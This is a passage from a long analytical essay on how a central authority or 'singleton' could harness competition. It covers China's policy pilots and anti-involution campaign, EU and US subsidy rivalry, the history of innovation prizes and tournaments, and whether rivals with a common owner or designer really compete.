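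They trace nearly half of the bias to politics. Local leaders who took part in a successful experiment were 22.3 per cent more likely to be promoted, and ambitious leaders joined more experiments. When a province's former official became a minister, that ministry assigned the province 28.8 per cent more experiments. Places with recent unrest were less likely to be chosen, even though a policy might well work differently there.

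Local leaders also worked unusually hard to make the trials succeed. County governments spent about 5 per cent more on the relevant policy area during an experiment, and leaders with better promotion prospects raised spending more. When the policy went national, the other counties didn't spend extra.

Wang and Yang found that the central government only partly allowed for these advantages. They looked at chance events unrelated to the policy, such as an unexpected rise in a county's income from land sales. If land revenue doubled during a trial, the policy was 2.9 percentage points more likely to become national. Replacing a local leader with a more ambitious one had a similar effect. The central government was crediting the policy with results that came from the county's money or the leader's effort.

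On average, a policy's effect on local growth was 74 per cent smaller once the policy spread beyond the test sites. Places that resembled the test sites gained most, so policies chosen this way tended to favour richer regions. In one experiment, provinces gave more than 1,100 counties greater control over their own finances. Richer counties gained and poorer ones lost. Wang and Yang calculate that extending the reform to the whole country would have had a net effect of about zero, and Beijing did not extend it.

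An overseer could remove part of this bias by choosing sites at random and sending evaluators who owed nothing to the local leader. It would be harder to keep leaders from making a special effort, because the prospect of promotion persuades many of them to take part. Wang and Yang contrast China with federal systems, where theory predicts too few experiments because each region would rather wait and copy its neighbours. They also cite research on American states that found little evidence that richer states take the lead on new policies. Their study doesn't compare China's experiments with having none, and even a biased trial may prevent a disaster that a national launch would have caused.

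### Forbidding "involution"

Since 2024 China has been trying to stop destructive competition without stopping the useful kind. It calls the problem *neijuan*, or "involution". The anthropologist Clifford Geertz had earlier used the English word to describe rice farming in Java, where more and more people worked the same fields without becoming better off. Chinese officials apply it to price wars that leave a whole industry losing money, and to local governments that outbid one another for factories.

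The campaign began when the Party's Politburo warned against "involution-style" competition in July 2024. A fair competition regulation that took effect in August bars local governments from offering particular companies tax breaks or subsidies without approval from above. A revised Anti-Unfair Competition Law, in force since October 2025, forbids online platforms from forcing merchants to sell below cost. It also bars large companies from using their position to delay payments to small suppliers. The government published draft changes to the Price Law in July 2025, but was still working on them more than a year later.

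In September 2026 Shu Wei, a deputy head of China's market regulator, promised to steer companies away from "a race to the bottom" and towards better quality, according to Global Times' *China's top market regulator to curb 'involution-style' competition* (2026). China.com.cn's *How to Rectify "Involution-Style" Competition* (2026) reports that officials had dealt with 29,000 cases involving shoddy, cheap goods by the end of August. That figure measures enforcement activity and doesn't separate cases involving a destructive race from ordinary fraud.

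The hardest part is deciding when a price is too low. Under a notice of 10 September, regulators must compare a company's price with its own cost of making the product or, if they can't work that out, with the industry's average cost less a margin (Xinhua, *China moves to curb disorderly low-price competition in key industrial products*, 2026). Suppose a factory has fixed costs of 400 and spends another 2 on each solar panel. A panel costs it 6 if it sells 100 and 10 if it sells 50. When there are too many factories, it will still sell at 5, because each sale brings in 3 towards its fixed costs. That price is below cost even though the factory has no plan to ruin a rival, and such prices are also how a market gets its weakest factories to close.

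Using the industry's average cost would protect less efficient companies from competition. If the average was 10 and prices could be up to 10 per cent below it, a company that had learned to make a panel for 7 still couldn't charge less than 9. The notice rightly puts each company's own costs first, but those are also the figures a company can most easily adjust.

Solar power has been the hardest test. Sorensen reports in *China Says It Has Too Much Competition* that China is on track to make five to eight times as many panels as it is expected to need at home. In January 2026 the market regulator warned makers of polysilicon, the raw material for most panels, not to coordinate their prices or output. In August eight of them jointly pledged not to sell below a cost benchmark (Zhang 2026, *Eight major polysilicon producers in China pledge to avoid below-cost sales*). Whether such a pledge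 amounts to a cartel depends largely on who sets the benchmark.

The pledge did not quickly end the losses. In early September, polysilicon still sold for less than its average production cost, according to China Economic Review's *Beijing moves to rein in solar price war* (2026). *Top Chinese PV players' combined deficit tops RMB10 billion in H1 2026* (Touriño Jacobo, 2026) puts the leading solar companies' combined loss for the first half of the year at more than 10 billion yuan.

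The government stepped in on batteries before the factories were built. In the first seven months of 2026, companies signed 100 expansion projects with a planned capacity of about one and a half times China's 2025 output. *China Pauses New Battery Projects Pending Capacity Review* (Lu, 2026) reports that regulators have suspended new projects until a review at the end of the year. Companies that use more of their existing capacity will get priority for permission to build, according to Lu's Chinese-language report for Caixin (2026). A company could cut prices to keep its machines busy and gain priority, which would continue the price war. The pause also excludes any company that has a better battery but no factory yet.

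Factory prices were 5.7 per cent higher in October 2026 than a year earlier, but the campaign explains little of the rise. Prices had fallen for more than three years until around the start of the Iran war (Hürriyet Daily News' *China's producer prices top forecasts in October*). The economist quoted in that article attributes the rise to energy and to electronics for AI. Xinhua's *China's PPI continues monthly rise on higher energy prices* (2026) attributes over 80 per cent of that month's increase to six industries, most of them in energy. Car prices at the factory stopped falling after three months, which may be a small success for the campaign. Consumer prices barely moved, so many manufacturers had to pay more for materials without being able to charge more for their products.

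Some critics think the government has misdiagnosed the problem. Li Wei, a professor at a Beijing business school, argues in CKGSB Knowledge's *Anti-Involution, Overcapacity and China's Domestic Demand Problem* that weak demand at home matters more than overcapacity. If so, a minimum price would leave companies with unsold goods that they could otherwise have sold cheaply. Both explanations can be true, because local governments that paid for too many factories had less to spend on their residents.

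Local governments have also found ways around the rules. In a November commentary for the business news service Yicai, Wu, Xie and Lang (2026) describe several localities competing for each of the few companies still willing to expand. With the old tax breaks gone, some localities build the factory, buy the machines and recruit the staff, so that the company only has to send managers. Some companies move a minor department to qualify for local government contracts. Formula One teams found similar gaps in their cost cap, but a team that wastes its own money has less to spend on racing. A local leader, however, may have been promoted elsewhere before the factory fails.

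If the campaign stops cities from spending money to lure companies, they may use it to keep their own weak ones alive, a problem that follows from Qian and Roland's model. That would prolong the glut, because prices can't recover until some factories close.

### Brussels and the American states

The European Union has policed subsidies between regions for much longer. Its founding treaty of 1957 banned state aid that distorts competition by favouring particular companies and affects trade between members, but allowed exceptions for purposes such as helping poor regions. Governments must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, before granting most large subsidies. If they don't, it can order them to recover the money from the company. In 2016 it ordered Ireland to collect up to €13 billion in unpaid tax from Apple. Ireland fought the order in court because it wanted to remain attractive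 to companies like Apple, but lost in 2024.

This system comes close to bounded competition. Members can still compete through better schools, simpler laws or a low tax rate that applies to every company. The Commission mainly asks whether a government is favouring some companies over others, and doesn't need to work out whether a price is fair or an industry has too many factories. Its question is narrower than the one China's regulators face, though companies and governments still argue over it for years.

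The Commission has loosened the limits in emergencies. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, it allowed much more aid, and Germany and France accounted for 77 per cent of what it approved over the following months. In 2023 it also let members match subsidies offered outside the EU. Germany used this rule to promise the Swedish company Northvolt €902 million for a battery factory that might otherwise have gone to the United States. Northvolt went bankrupt in 2025, before the factory had made any batteries. A singleton would find it easier to keep such limits in place, since no foreign government could outbid its regions.

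The US Constitution bars states from imposing tariffs on one another's goods but does not clearly stop them from bidding for companies. Cailin Slattery and Owen Zidar estimated in 2020 that state and local governments spend at least $30 billion a year on business incentives. In 2017 Wisconsin offered the electronics maker Foxconn about $3 billion for a factory that was to employ 13,000 people. Four years later, the two sides cut the plan to fewer than 1,500 jobs.

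Bidding sometimes sends a factory where it is most useful. Suppose a factory would bring benefits of 100 to one state and 60 to another, but the company would save 10 by choosing the second. Without subsidies, the company chooses the second state and the country loses 30. With bidding, the first state can win by offering slightly more than 70. Michael Greenstone, Richard Hornbeck and Enrico Moretti compared counties that won large factories with the runners-up, and found that existing plants in the winning counties were 12 per cent more productive five years later. But if both states would gain 100 and the company had no preference, bidding would raise the subsidy to 100. The winning state's taxpayers would then give the whole benefit to the company's owners, for a factory the state had an even chance of getting without a subsidy.

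States have found it hard to stop bidding for each other's companies by themselves. Kansas and Missouri spent years paying companies to move a few miles across the border that divides Kansas City. They agreed to a partial truce in 2019, but in 2025 Kansas persuaded the Chiefs, the city's American football team, to leave Missouri by offering to finance a large part of a new stadium.

### What came from outside

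A sovereign can evidently sustain strong rivalry among its regions for decades and restrain some of its worst forms. But none of these sovereigns ruled the whole world. Shenzhen, the most famous of China's experimental zones, borders Hong Kong, which was under British rule in the first years of reform and supplied more than half of China's foreign investment in that period. Foreign customers bought much of what the competing cities made. A world state would have no foreign customers, so if solar panels now pile up in warehouses because Chinese households can't buy them all, a world state would have had the same trouble from the beginning.

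Many of the ideas came from abroad too. Shenzhen held China's first auction of land-use rights in 1987 after studying Hong Kong's system. The city of Wuhu started making cars with a second-hand Ford engine line from Britain, as Rivaton and Southwood recount. Beijing announced its carbon-trading experiment in 2011, six years after the EU opened a carbon market. Regions can also learn from each other, and a singleton's regions could do the same. Wisconsin passed America's first unemployment insurance law in 1932, and Congress drew on it three years later.

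China's leaders also learned how far behind they were by looking abroad. Deng Xiaoping visited Japan and Singapore in 1978, just before he began the reforms, and saw that countries with similar disadvantages had become far richer. He could not have learned this from a ranking of Chinese provinces, because all of them had the same national policies. To get the same information, a singleton would have to let some regions reject its most basic policies and then leave them alone long enough to see the results.

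Outsiders can check figures as well. The economist John Fernald and his colleagues tested China's growth statistics against other countries' records of their exports to China, which Chinese officials could not alter. Within a singleton, satellites could still measure lights at night, and regions could keep records of what they sold to one another. But the people who kept those records would need protection from any official they embarrassed, including those at the top.

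## Prizes and tournaments designed by a central authority

A singleton that knows what it wants can announce a goal, offer a prize and let people compete to reach it. This may be the most direct way for it to get competitive effort without giving up control. If it only compares its regions, it can only reward what they already happen to be doing.

### Effort, luck and the gap between prizes

Companies sometimes triple a vice-president's pay when they promote that person to president, even though the person's skills have not tripled. *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts* (Lazear and Rosen, 1981) explains the raise as a prize. Vice-presidents who hope to win it work harder for years, and their extra work can cover the cost of the high salary before the company pays it.

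In their model, two equally able entrants compete for a winner's prize W₁ and a loser's prize W₂. Each entrant's output is its effort plus luck, and the higher output wins. An entrant adds effort until the cost of a little more equals the gap between the prizes multiplied by the resulting increase in its chance of winning. Because both entrants try equally hard, a little more effort changes the result only when their luck is nearly equal. Each entrant therefore works until C′(e) = (W₁ − W₂) × g(0), where C′(e) is the cost of one more unit of effort and g(0) measures how likely nearly equal luck is. If each entrant's luck independently follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, g(0) is 1/(2σ√π).

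Suppose the winner gets 100 and the loser nothing, e units of effort cost e²/2, and each entrant's luck has a standard deviation of 5.64. Then g(0) is 0.05, and each entrant puts in 5 units of effort at a cost of 12.5. Doubling the gap between the prizes would double their effort, and doubling the standard deviation would halve it. Giving both entrants an extra 50 would make more people want to enter but wouldn't make them work harder.

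An overseer could get the same effort by paying 5 for each unit of output, but it would have to measure output. A tournament only requires a ranking, and judges can often tell which of two designs is better without being able to say what either is worth. Ranking also removes luck that affects everyone, as when voters compare governors. *A Comparison of Tournaments and Contracts* shows that a tournament beats individual contracts if this shared luck varies enough, and that individual contracts are better if there is none.

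However, a tournament needs some individual luck. If a slightly better entry were certain to win, each entrant would want to slightly outdo the other until one gave up, and effort would never settle at a stable level. Lazear and Rosen therefore assume that chance plays a substantial part in the outcome.

### Two entrants or twenty

A research sponsor usually wants one good design. Curtis Taylor in 1995, Richard Fullerton and Preston McAfee in 1999, and Yeon-Koo Che and Ian Gale in 2003 argued that such a sponsor should restrict entry, in some models to two competitors. In the earlier contest for a prize of 100, each rival spends 25 if there are two but only 9 if there are ten, and a sponsor that will use only the best design gains little from ten low-effort attempts. Fullerton and McAfee proposed auctioning the places so that the strongest candidates would pay to enter.

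Sponsors often let anyone enter. In 1418 Florence invited anyone to propose a way to build its cathedral's dome, and chose the design of a goldsmith, Filippo Brunelleschi. *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests* (Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani, 2011) tested whether open entry makes sense, using 9,661 contests on the programming site TopCoder. The site gave the same problem to several groups at once. Most groups had between 15 and 20 people, and their size varied partly because some people who signed up never appeared.

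Each extra entrant lowered the average score by about 4.6 points, from a typical score of 283. An extra entrant lowered the best score by 5.5 points when the problem belonged to one field and had a standard solution, but raised it by about 2.2 points when the problem combined several fields. More competition made people try less hard, but each extra person also added a chance that somebody would find the right approach.

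The gain is small, and these contests took little more than an hour. A company deciding whether to spend millions on a prototype might care much more about how many rivals it had. The comparison also can't show whether fifteen entrants do better than two. But it suggests that the case for two entrants is weaker when nobody knows which approach will work, as is usual in research.

Generous funding can reduce effort too. *A Model of Challenge Funds* (Boleslavsky, Carlin and Cotton, 2021) examines grant competitions in which applicants can improve their proposals before submitting them. In the model, if a fund doesn't test proposals and can fund 75 out of every 100, applicants compete until each winning proposal has a 50 per cent chance of success, and about 37 succeed. If the same fund can back 91, a 30 per cent chance is enough to win, and about 27 succeed.

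A perfect test of every proposal would also reduce the number of successes, to 25, because applicants would no longer have to compete to reach a common standard. But the fund would make only 25 grants, and all of them would succeed. Whether that is better depends on the cost of a grant relative to the value of a success.

### The clockmaker and the commissioners

Many famous prizes reward anyone who meets a fixed standard. In Lazear and Rosen's model, people work as hard to meet a well-chosen standard as they would to beat a rival. In 1714 the British Parliament offered £20,000 for a way to find a ship's longitude, its east–west position, to within half a degree, and smaller sums for less accurate methods. According to Cambridge Digital Library, the method also had to be "practicable and useful at sea".

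*Why innovation prizes fail* (Works in Progress, 2022) recounts that the commissioners who judged the longitude prize rejected more than a hundred poor proposals and did not formally meet for 23 years. When they did meet, they gave a grant to John Harrison, a clockmaker who was trying to build a clock that kept good time on a moving ship. A navigator with such a clock could find the ship's longitude by comparing the time at home with the local time, since each hour of difference equals 15 degrees. The commissioners supported his work for three decades.

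In 1764 Harrison's fourth timekeeper went to Barbados on a naval ship. The Naval Historical Society of Australia gives the timekeeper's error as 38.4 seconds in seven weeks, or 9.6 nautical miles, well within the 30 the Act allowed. The commissioners still wouldn't pay in full. Royal Museums Greenwich's *Proposal by the Board of Longitude to pay John Harrison* records that they offered him part of the money for handing over his timekeepers and explaining how the watch worked, and the rest only when other timekeepers had passed a trial. Parliament put similar terms into law. In 1773, after the king took up Harrison's case, Parliament voted him a further £8,750.

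The commissioners had a point, because a navy has little use for a watch that only one man can make. "Useful" could be read to require that others be able to make it too, but Parliament did not spell this out in 1714 and could hardly have foreseen the problem.

It is hard to say how much the reward achieved. Harrison had been working on clocks for over a decade before he approached the commissioners, and Works in Progress gives most of the credit to the grants. Burton and Nicholas (2017), in *Prizes, patents and the search for longitude*, think the prize drew important inventors into the field, while the grants paid for research and patents encouraged inventors to publish their methods. But Khan (2015), in *Inventing Prizes*, points out that other European governments had offered large sums for the same discovery and got nothing, so money alone was evidently not enough.

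### A century of farm machinery

The Royal Agricultural Society of England provides much better evidence, because it ran contests for a hundred years. Each year it published a list of the machines it wanted, and its engineers tested the entries, often on working farms. In *Inducement Prizes and Innovation*, Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas (2011) counted 15,032 entries and 1,986 awards between 1839 and 1939.

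From 1856 to 1872, one society rotated its prizes among three groups of machines on a schedule it had fixed in advance. This makes it easier to separate the prizes' effect from invention that was already under way. Each additional medal was associated with about 8 per cent more patents in that field, and 18 per cent more of the patents that owners later paid to renew. Doubling the prize money raised patenting by less than 1 per cent. The average cash prize was about a third of the price of one machine, so makers probably wanted medals mainly to advertise their machines.

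Brunt and colleagues found no reliable effect on patents over the whole century. Even in the rotation years, some inventors may have filed patents only because they were about to show their machines in public, or waited until it was their field's turn. But inventors didn't seem to be switching from one kind of machine to another, so the prizes probably made at least some inventions happen sooner.

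In 1877 the Society's judges withheld a gold medal for a sheaf-binding machine because none of the entries worked well enough, including one from the American manufacturer Cyrus McCormick. He won it the next year with an improved version. Established British manufacturers complained that the prizes were "an undue stimulus to competition", which suggests that the prizes were increasing competition as the Society intended.

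### What committees ask for

The Society for the Encouragement of Arts, Manufactures and Commerce, now the Royal Society of Arts, had less success. In *Prestige and Profit*, Khan (2017) found that the society proposed almost 6,000 prizes between 1754 and 1782 and paid only about a third of them. Because it refused to reward patented inventions, inventors had to choose between a prize and a patent, and those with something valuable to sell usually took the patent.

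Many members were landowners, and the committees offered many prizes for things landowners cared about, such as planting trees. Personal influence affected some awards. In 1795 the Society offered prizes for spinning wheels, decades after manufacturers had begun spinning by machine. The Society eventually lost faith in prizes and campaigned for a better patent system instead.

Works in Progress defends the Society's ban on patented inventions as a way to avoid paying for things that people would have invented anyway. The Society rewarded an inventor of the lifeboat and gave prizes for a magnetic device that kept metal dust out of needle-grinders' lungs and a tool for cleaning chimneys without sending children up them. Sailors and chimney sweeps' boys could not have paid an inventor much. It is therefore unfair to blame the Society for leaving steam engines and cotton mills to others, although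 this defense doesn't cover the spinning wheels.

### Driverless cars, vaccines and carbon

In March 2004 DARPA, the US military's research agency, offered $1 million for a vehicle that could drive itself across 142 miles of the Mojave Desert within ten hours. The best entry got about seven miles. DARPA doubled the prize and tried again the next year. Five vehicles completed the 132-mile course, and Stanford University's won in just under seven hours. In 2007 six vehicles completed a third contest, in which they had to obey traffic rules in a mock town.

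DARPA's test was excellent because anyone could see whether a vehicle had finished, and nobody had to choose the technology beforehand. The contests also trained many of the people who later built driverless cars and introduced them to one another, and Google hired leading members of the Stanford and Carnegie Mellon teams. But it took companies more than a decade and billions of dollars to turn the vehicles into a taxi service. DARPA also gave some teams in the 2007 contest up to $1 million each for development, so it didn't rely only on prizes.

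Entrants often compete mainly for something other than the prize money. Brunt and colleagues report that 26 teams spent over $100 million trying to win a $10 million prize for private spaceflight, which SpaceShipOne won in 2004. In the earlier contest model, equal rivals never spend more in total than the prize is worth, so these teams must have valued something else, such as publicity or future customers. An overseer that replaced markets with prizes might lose much of this extra effort.

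A large buyer can promise sales instead of a prize. In 2007 several governments and the Gates Foundation promised $1.5 billion for vaccines against pneumococcal disease, which kills many young children in poor countries. Under this advance market commitment, they paid by the dose "rather than one giant cheque" (The Living Library). Companies that joined agreed to sell the vaccine to poor countries for no more than $3.50 a dose for ten years, and received another $3.50 a dose on roughly the first fifth of the doses.

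Pfizer and GlaxoSmithKline joined the commitment in 2010, and health workers have since vaccinated well over 100 million children. The commitment plausibly persuaded both companies to build enough capacity to supply poor countries, but it didn't lead to the invention of the vaccines, which they had nearly finished developing for rich countries. Critics argued that the sponsors had overpaid two large companies for something they could already make. The design sensibly required governments to request the vaccine, and usually contribute to its cost, before a company earned anything, so passing every test was not enough.

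The largest recent prize had no such check. In 2021 Elon Musk funded a $100 million competition, run by the XPRIZE Foundation, to remove carbon dioxide from the air. Finalists had to remove 1,000 tonnes in a year and show that they could eventually remove billions. In April 2025 the foundation awarded $50 million to Mati Carbon, which spreads crushed basalt on small farms in India, where the rock reacts with rainwater and carbon dioxide.

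The three runners-up used rock, plant matter or organic waste. Neither they nor the winner used machines that filter air, perhaps because such facilities can take longer to build than the contest allowed. A deadline can thus favour a technology for reasons that have little to do with its long-term promise. Carbon removal is also harder to check than a drive across a desert, because scientists have to estimate from samples how much carbon the rock has captured. The prize attracted more than a thousand teams, but it is too early to tell whether it has made carbon removal cheaper.

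### Winning without doing what the sponsor wanted

A prize can set an exact target and still not get the sponsor quite what it needs. In 2006 Netflix offered $1 million for software that predicted customers' film ratings 10 per cent more accurately than its own. A team achieved this in 2009, but Khan notes that Netflix got only limited use from the winning code. The extra accuracy did not justify the engineering work, and the company's business had changed by then. Unlike the Chinese officials who invented growth figures to win promotion, the team met its target honestly.

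Rewards for rank also make it profitable to hold others back. In the example with a gap of 100, producing one more unit improves an entrant's expected winnings by 5, and so does spoiling one unit of the other's work. If each spoils two units, the ranking stays the same and their total output falls from 10 to 6. In a 2010 experiment by Jeffrey Carpenter and two colleagues, people stuffing envelopes for a bonus marked down one another's work, and did less when they expected others to mark them down.

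Some sponsors make use of entrants' impulse to hurt their rivals. On TopCoder, entrants can attack a rival's program by showing that it fails on a particular input. This hurts the rival only by exposing a real mistake, and the sponsor ends up with a more reliable winner. Such a rule would be harder to set for regional governors, who can damage one another in ways that improve nothing.

Entrants can also agree not to try. If both did nothing, each would keep an even chance of winning the 100 and save the 12.5 that its effort costs. But each would be tempted to break the agreement, because a little effort would then greatly improve its odds. The agreement is more likely to last if the same few entrants meet repeatedly and can watch one another, which is a drawback of restricting entry to two.

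The sponsor may also break its promise to pay. In 1775 the French Academy of Sciences offered a prize for making soda from salt. Nicolas Leblanc found a way to do it but never received the prize, and the revolutionary government took his factory. Khan argues that each unpaid prize makes inventors trust the next one less. Harrison could appeal above the commissioners to the king and Parliament, but an inventor cheated by a singleton would have no higher authority to appeal to.

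### What nobody can put on a list

A sponsor offering a prize has to decide what to ask for and what it is worth. The Society of Arts once offered £10 for marbled paper, then raised the sum to £100 when makers complained that the secret was worth far more. A patent avoids both decisions. Officials check that an invention is new, and buyers decide whether they want it and how much they will pay. According to Khan, the economist Brian Wright concluded in 1983 that patents tend to do better than other incentives when the sponsor can't judge an invention's value or cost.

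Patents, by contrast, reward only what people can pay for, and they let the owner charge more than the invention costs to make. Prizes and advance commitments therefore work best where customers are poor or the benefits go to everyone. A singleton could use patents alongside prizes and advance commitments, as long as it left people with money of their own and let them spend it on things it thought foolish.

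A central authority could also reward inventions it hadn't asked for. The agricultural society announced 205 silver medals but awarded 498, because its judges could honour good machines that appeared unexpectedly. Judges who give prizes afterwards only have to recognise a good idea, which is easier than imagining one. But inventors must believe the judges will recognise their ideas, and an inventor whose idea the experts think absurd has little reason to expect a medal.

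Contests seem to work best when the sponsor can check a result without knowing how to produce it. Since 1994, for example, researchers have competed to predict the shapes of proteins. The organisers use proteins whose shapes laboratories have measured but not yet published, so entrants can't look up the answers. In 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted many of the shapes about as accurately as laboratories could measure them. Works in Progress concludes that prizes are good at promoting refinements and bad at promoting revolutions. That may be too pessimistic, since AlphaFold changed how biologists work. But the organisers knew exactly what they were looking for.

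A central authority can therefore order a vehicle that crosses a desert, a proof of a stated theorem or a cheaper way to make a known drug, but not a discovery whose uses nobody has thought of. When Theodore Maiman built the first working laser in 1960, his assistant joked that it was a solution looking for a problem. A committee might have offered a prize for the device, but it could hardly have asked for barcode scanners or laser eye surgery, uses that other people found later, once they had lasers to experiment with.

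A central authority would find it hardest to use prizes to get evidence that it is wrong. Software companies pay outsiders to find security flaws, which works because the finder can demonstrate the flaw by breaking in. The authority could likewise offer a prize for proof that one of its policies was failing. But the policy's effects may take decades to appear and are open to argument, and the judges would work for the authority that chose the policy.

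## Do rivals with one owner or one designer really compete?

The overseer of a contest might also own all the entrants or, if they are machines, have built them. Whether such entrants really compete depends on what they share. If they share an owner, one party collects all their earnings. If they share final goals, they rank every outcome in the same order. If they share ways of thinking, they notice the same things and make the same mistakes.

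Agents can share an owner, goals or habits without sharing the other two. The players of two football clubs may hate losing to each other even if one person owns both clubs. Two doctors may both want a patient to recover but disagree about the treatment because they trained in different places. Two copies of a chess program that play each other have opposite goals but the same habits.

### When everyone wants the same thing

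The economic theory of agents with shared goals goes back to 1950s work such as Marschak and Radner's *Economic Theory of Teams. Chapter 2* (1958). Radner (2018) defines a team as a group of decision-makers who have common interests and beliefs but control different decisions and may have different information. The economist Theodore Groves points out that such a team has no incentive problem, because its members have no conflict of interest.

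Suppose two researchers are looking for a cure. Approach A has a 60 per cent chance of working and approach B has a 40 per cent chance, and two people who try the same approach get the same result. If both try A, they find a cure 60 per cent of the time. If they split up, they find one 76 per cent of the time. Teammates would split up, and neither would mind taking the less promising approach. Rivals for a prize of 100, which they divide equally if both succeed, would both choose A, because each can then expect to win 30, while a rival who switched to B could expect only 28.

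So a contest inside a team is a method of search. The members may try several designs and keep the best, but whoever made a losing design is as pleased with the result as the winner. They can even use something like a market. Groves and Radner's *Allocation of Resources in a Team* (1972) studied prices purely as messages that help divide resources among members who must decide before the prices settle. Lange's factory managers might have misled the planning board to get more steel, but team members would have no reason to.

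A singleton staffed by such agents would avoid many of the problems of internal markets, including hidden bad news and fights over budgets. Its weakness would be that its members share the same beliefs. If they all think a third approach is hopeless, none will spend much on it, whereas an outsider who gives it a 30 per cent chance might stake everything on it. Members would also gain nothing by showing that the team's goal was a mistake.

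Copying one agent many times doesn't necessarily produce a team. Two identical merchants who each want to be the richest person in town have the same character but opposed goals. They would be a team only if both wanted the same one of them to be the richest.

### Paying agents separately

A designer can therefore create rivalry by giving its agents separate rewards. In the earlier two-entrant tournament, a gap of 100 between the prizes led each entrant to put in 5 units of effort. If each cared half as much about the other's winnings as about its own, the gap would be worth 50 to it, and it would put in 2.5 units. If each cared equally about both, the gap would have no effect on its effort.

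Programmers have used separate rewards in games for decades. In the early 1990s Gerald Tesauro of IBM built a program that learned backgammon by playing against itself and came to play nearly as well as the best humans. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go the same way, without studying human games. It won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. In self-play, a program always has an opponent of its own strength, and each side gains only by beating the other.

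Self-play can also go round in circles, as when a player of rock-paper-scissors learns to beat rock, then paper, then scissors, and ends up back where it started. To avoid this, DeepMind set up a league in 2019 to train AlphaStar, which played the strategy game StarCraft II. The main agents tried to beat everyone. Other agents, called exploiters, trained only to find weaknesses in the main agents or in the league as a whole. AlphaStar ranked above 99.8 per cent of active human players.

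The exploiters were real opponents even though one company had designed them all, but rivals with opposite goals can still share a blind spot. KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, had learned by playing an enormous number of games against itself. In 2022 researchers trained another program solely to beat it, and this attacker won more than 97 per cent of its games, although human amateurs could beat the attacker easily. KataGo misjudged large groups of stones that formed a circle, and the attacker exploited this. Kellin Pelrine, an amateur, learned the technique and won 14 of 15 games against a top program in 2023. KataGo's copies had not found the flaw in training, although they could have won games against each other by exploiting it.

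### An owner with two clubs

Separate rewards also don't protect a competitor from an owner who can move its resources elsewhere. The Cleveland Spiders, a baseball team in the National League, won 81 games and lost 68 in 1898. Their owners, the brothers Frank and Stanley Robison, then acquired the St. Louis Browns, who had finished last. On 29 March 1899 the brothers swapped almost all of the two teams' players, according to the Society for American Baseball Research's history *Cleveland Baseball at the Turn of the Twentieth Century*.

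Sports Illustrated's *Hard to Believe How Bad They Were* (1999) explains that Frank Robison expected a good team to draw bigger crowds in St. Louis. The pitcher Cy Young, who had won 241 games for Cleveland, went there with several other stars. One of them, Bobby Wallace, hit 12 home runs in 1899, as many as the remaining Spiders combined. The Spiders won 20 games and lost 134. Baseball-Reference's *1899 Spiders* puts their attendance for the season at about 6,000, and they played many of their home games in other cities. The league dropped Cleveland and three other clubs in 1900, and baseball later banned anyone from controlling two teams.

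The Cleveland players may have wanted to win as much as ever. An independent owner might also have sold Young if St. Louis had offered more than he was worth to Cleveland. But that owner would have wanted money or good players in return, because ticket sales in Cleveland would have been the owner's only income. The Robisons collected the money in both cities, so they could afford to ruin one team. Other clubs suffered too, since they had to play a team that few people would pay to see.

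### What the law counts as one competitor

American courts have had to decide when two organisations are really separate, because section 1 of the Sherman Act, the country's main antitrust law, covers only agreements between separate parties. In *Copperweld* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a parent company and a subsidiary it wholly owns cannot conspire with each other. It compared them to a team of horses with a single driver, because the parent "may assert full control at any moment", even if it usually leaves the subsidiary alone. The Court admitted this left a gap in the law, since one large company can restrain trade just as much as two smaller ones that agree to do so.

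The U.S. Supreme Court limited this rule in *American Needle, Inc. v. National Football League* (2010). The league's 32 teams had licensed their trademarks together, and a hat maker that lost its licence sued. The league argued that it was a single business. The Court asked whether the agreement joined "separate economic actors pursuing separate economic interests", and found that it did, because the teams had different owners and competed for fans, players and managers. The law firm Constantine Cannon's *American Needle Scores Touchdown Against NFL In Supreme Court* quotes the opinion's point that a hat maker could see the New Orleans Saints and the Indianapolis Colts as competing suppliers.

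On this reasoning, firms governed by a singleton are real competitors if they are independently owned, however strict its laws are, but not if the singleton owns them all. However, the Court was deciding who could break a particular law, and its ruling doesn't settle how hard commonly owned units will compete. Los Alamos and Livermore competed fiercely for decades although one government paid for both.

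### A small stake in every rival

Most large American companies now fall somewhere between these two cases. Investment firms such as BlackRock and Vanguard hold small stakes in nearly all of them, including direct rivals. If an airline cuts its fares and its profit rises by 10 while a competitor's falls by 15, an investor who owns the same share of both is worse off.

Azar, Schmalz and Tecu (2014) found in *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* that ticket prices on a route rose when the airlines flying it came to have more owners in common. The result held when they used only the ownership changes caused by BlackRock's purchase of a rival fund manager, a deal that had little to do with any particular route.

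Tecu (2021), in *“Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership” at Seven Years*, explains why the owners wouldn't have to give orders. An investor with a stake in only one airline would push it to compete, but an investor with stakes in every airline can fail to push any of them. It can also tolerate managers' pay packages that depend little on the company's performance. Antón, Ederer and colleagues (2023), in *Common Ownership, Competition, and Top Management Incentives*, detail this second mechanism. A manager with such a package has less reason to cut costs and fight for customers, and may never know why the board approved it.

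Dennis, Schenone and Gerardi (2022), in *Revisiting the Effect of Common Ownership on Pricing in the Airline Industry*, think the correlation between common ownership and ticket prices is probably spurious. The original measure combines who owns the airlines with each airline's market share on a route. When they replaced the ownership figures with made-up ones and kept the real market shares, the measure still rose with ticket prices. When they kept the real ownership figures and made up the market shares, the correlation disappeared. They also note that at least one major airline was in bankruptcy during half of the period, and that it is unclear how much control shareholders had during that time.

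Azar and his co-authors replied in *A Refutation of 'Common Ownership Does Not Have Anti-Competitive Effects'* that the test with made-up figures did not hold market shares fixed, although its designers had intended it to. Tecu adds that leaving out the bankruptcies strengthens the original result. The dispute over airlines is still hard to judge from outside, partly because an airline's market share and its prices affect each other.

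Evidence on medicines supports the original study's finding. *Common Ownership and Market Entry* (Newham, Seldeslachts and Banal-Estañol, 2025) studied makers of cheap generic drugs, which can enter a market once a brand-name drug loses its protection. The study covered 395 drug markets, according to the American Economic Association's *Shareholder overlap and drug market competition* (2026). The model predicts about 2.8 entrants within two years when there is no common ownership between the brand-name company and the generic makers, and about 1.6 at the highest level of common ownership in the data. This drop in entry is more worrying for innovation than a rise in fares would be, because the threat of entry is much of what keeps an established firm working.

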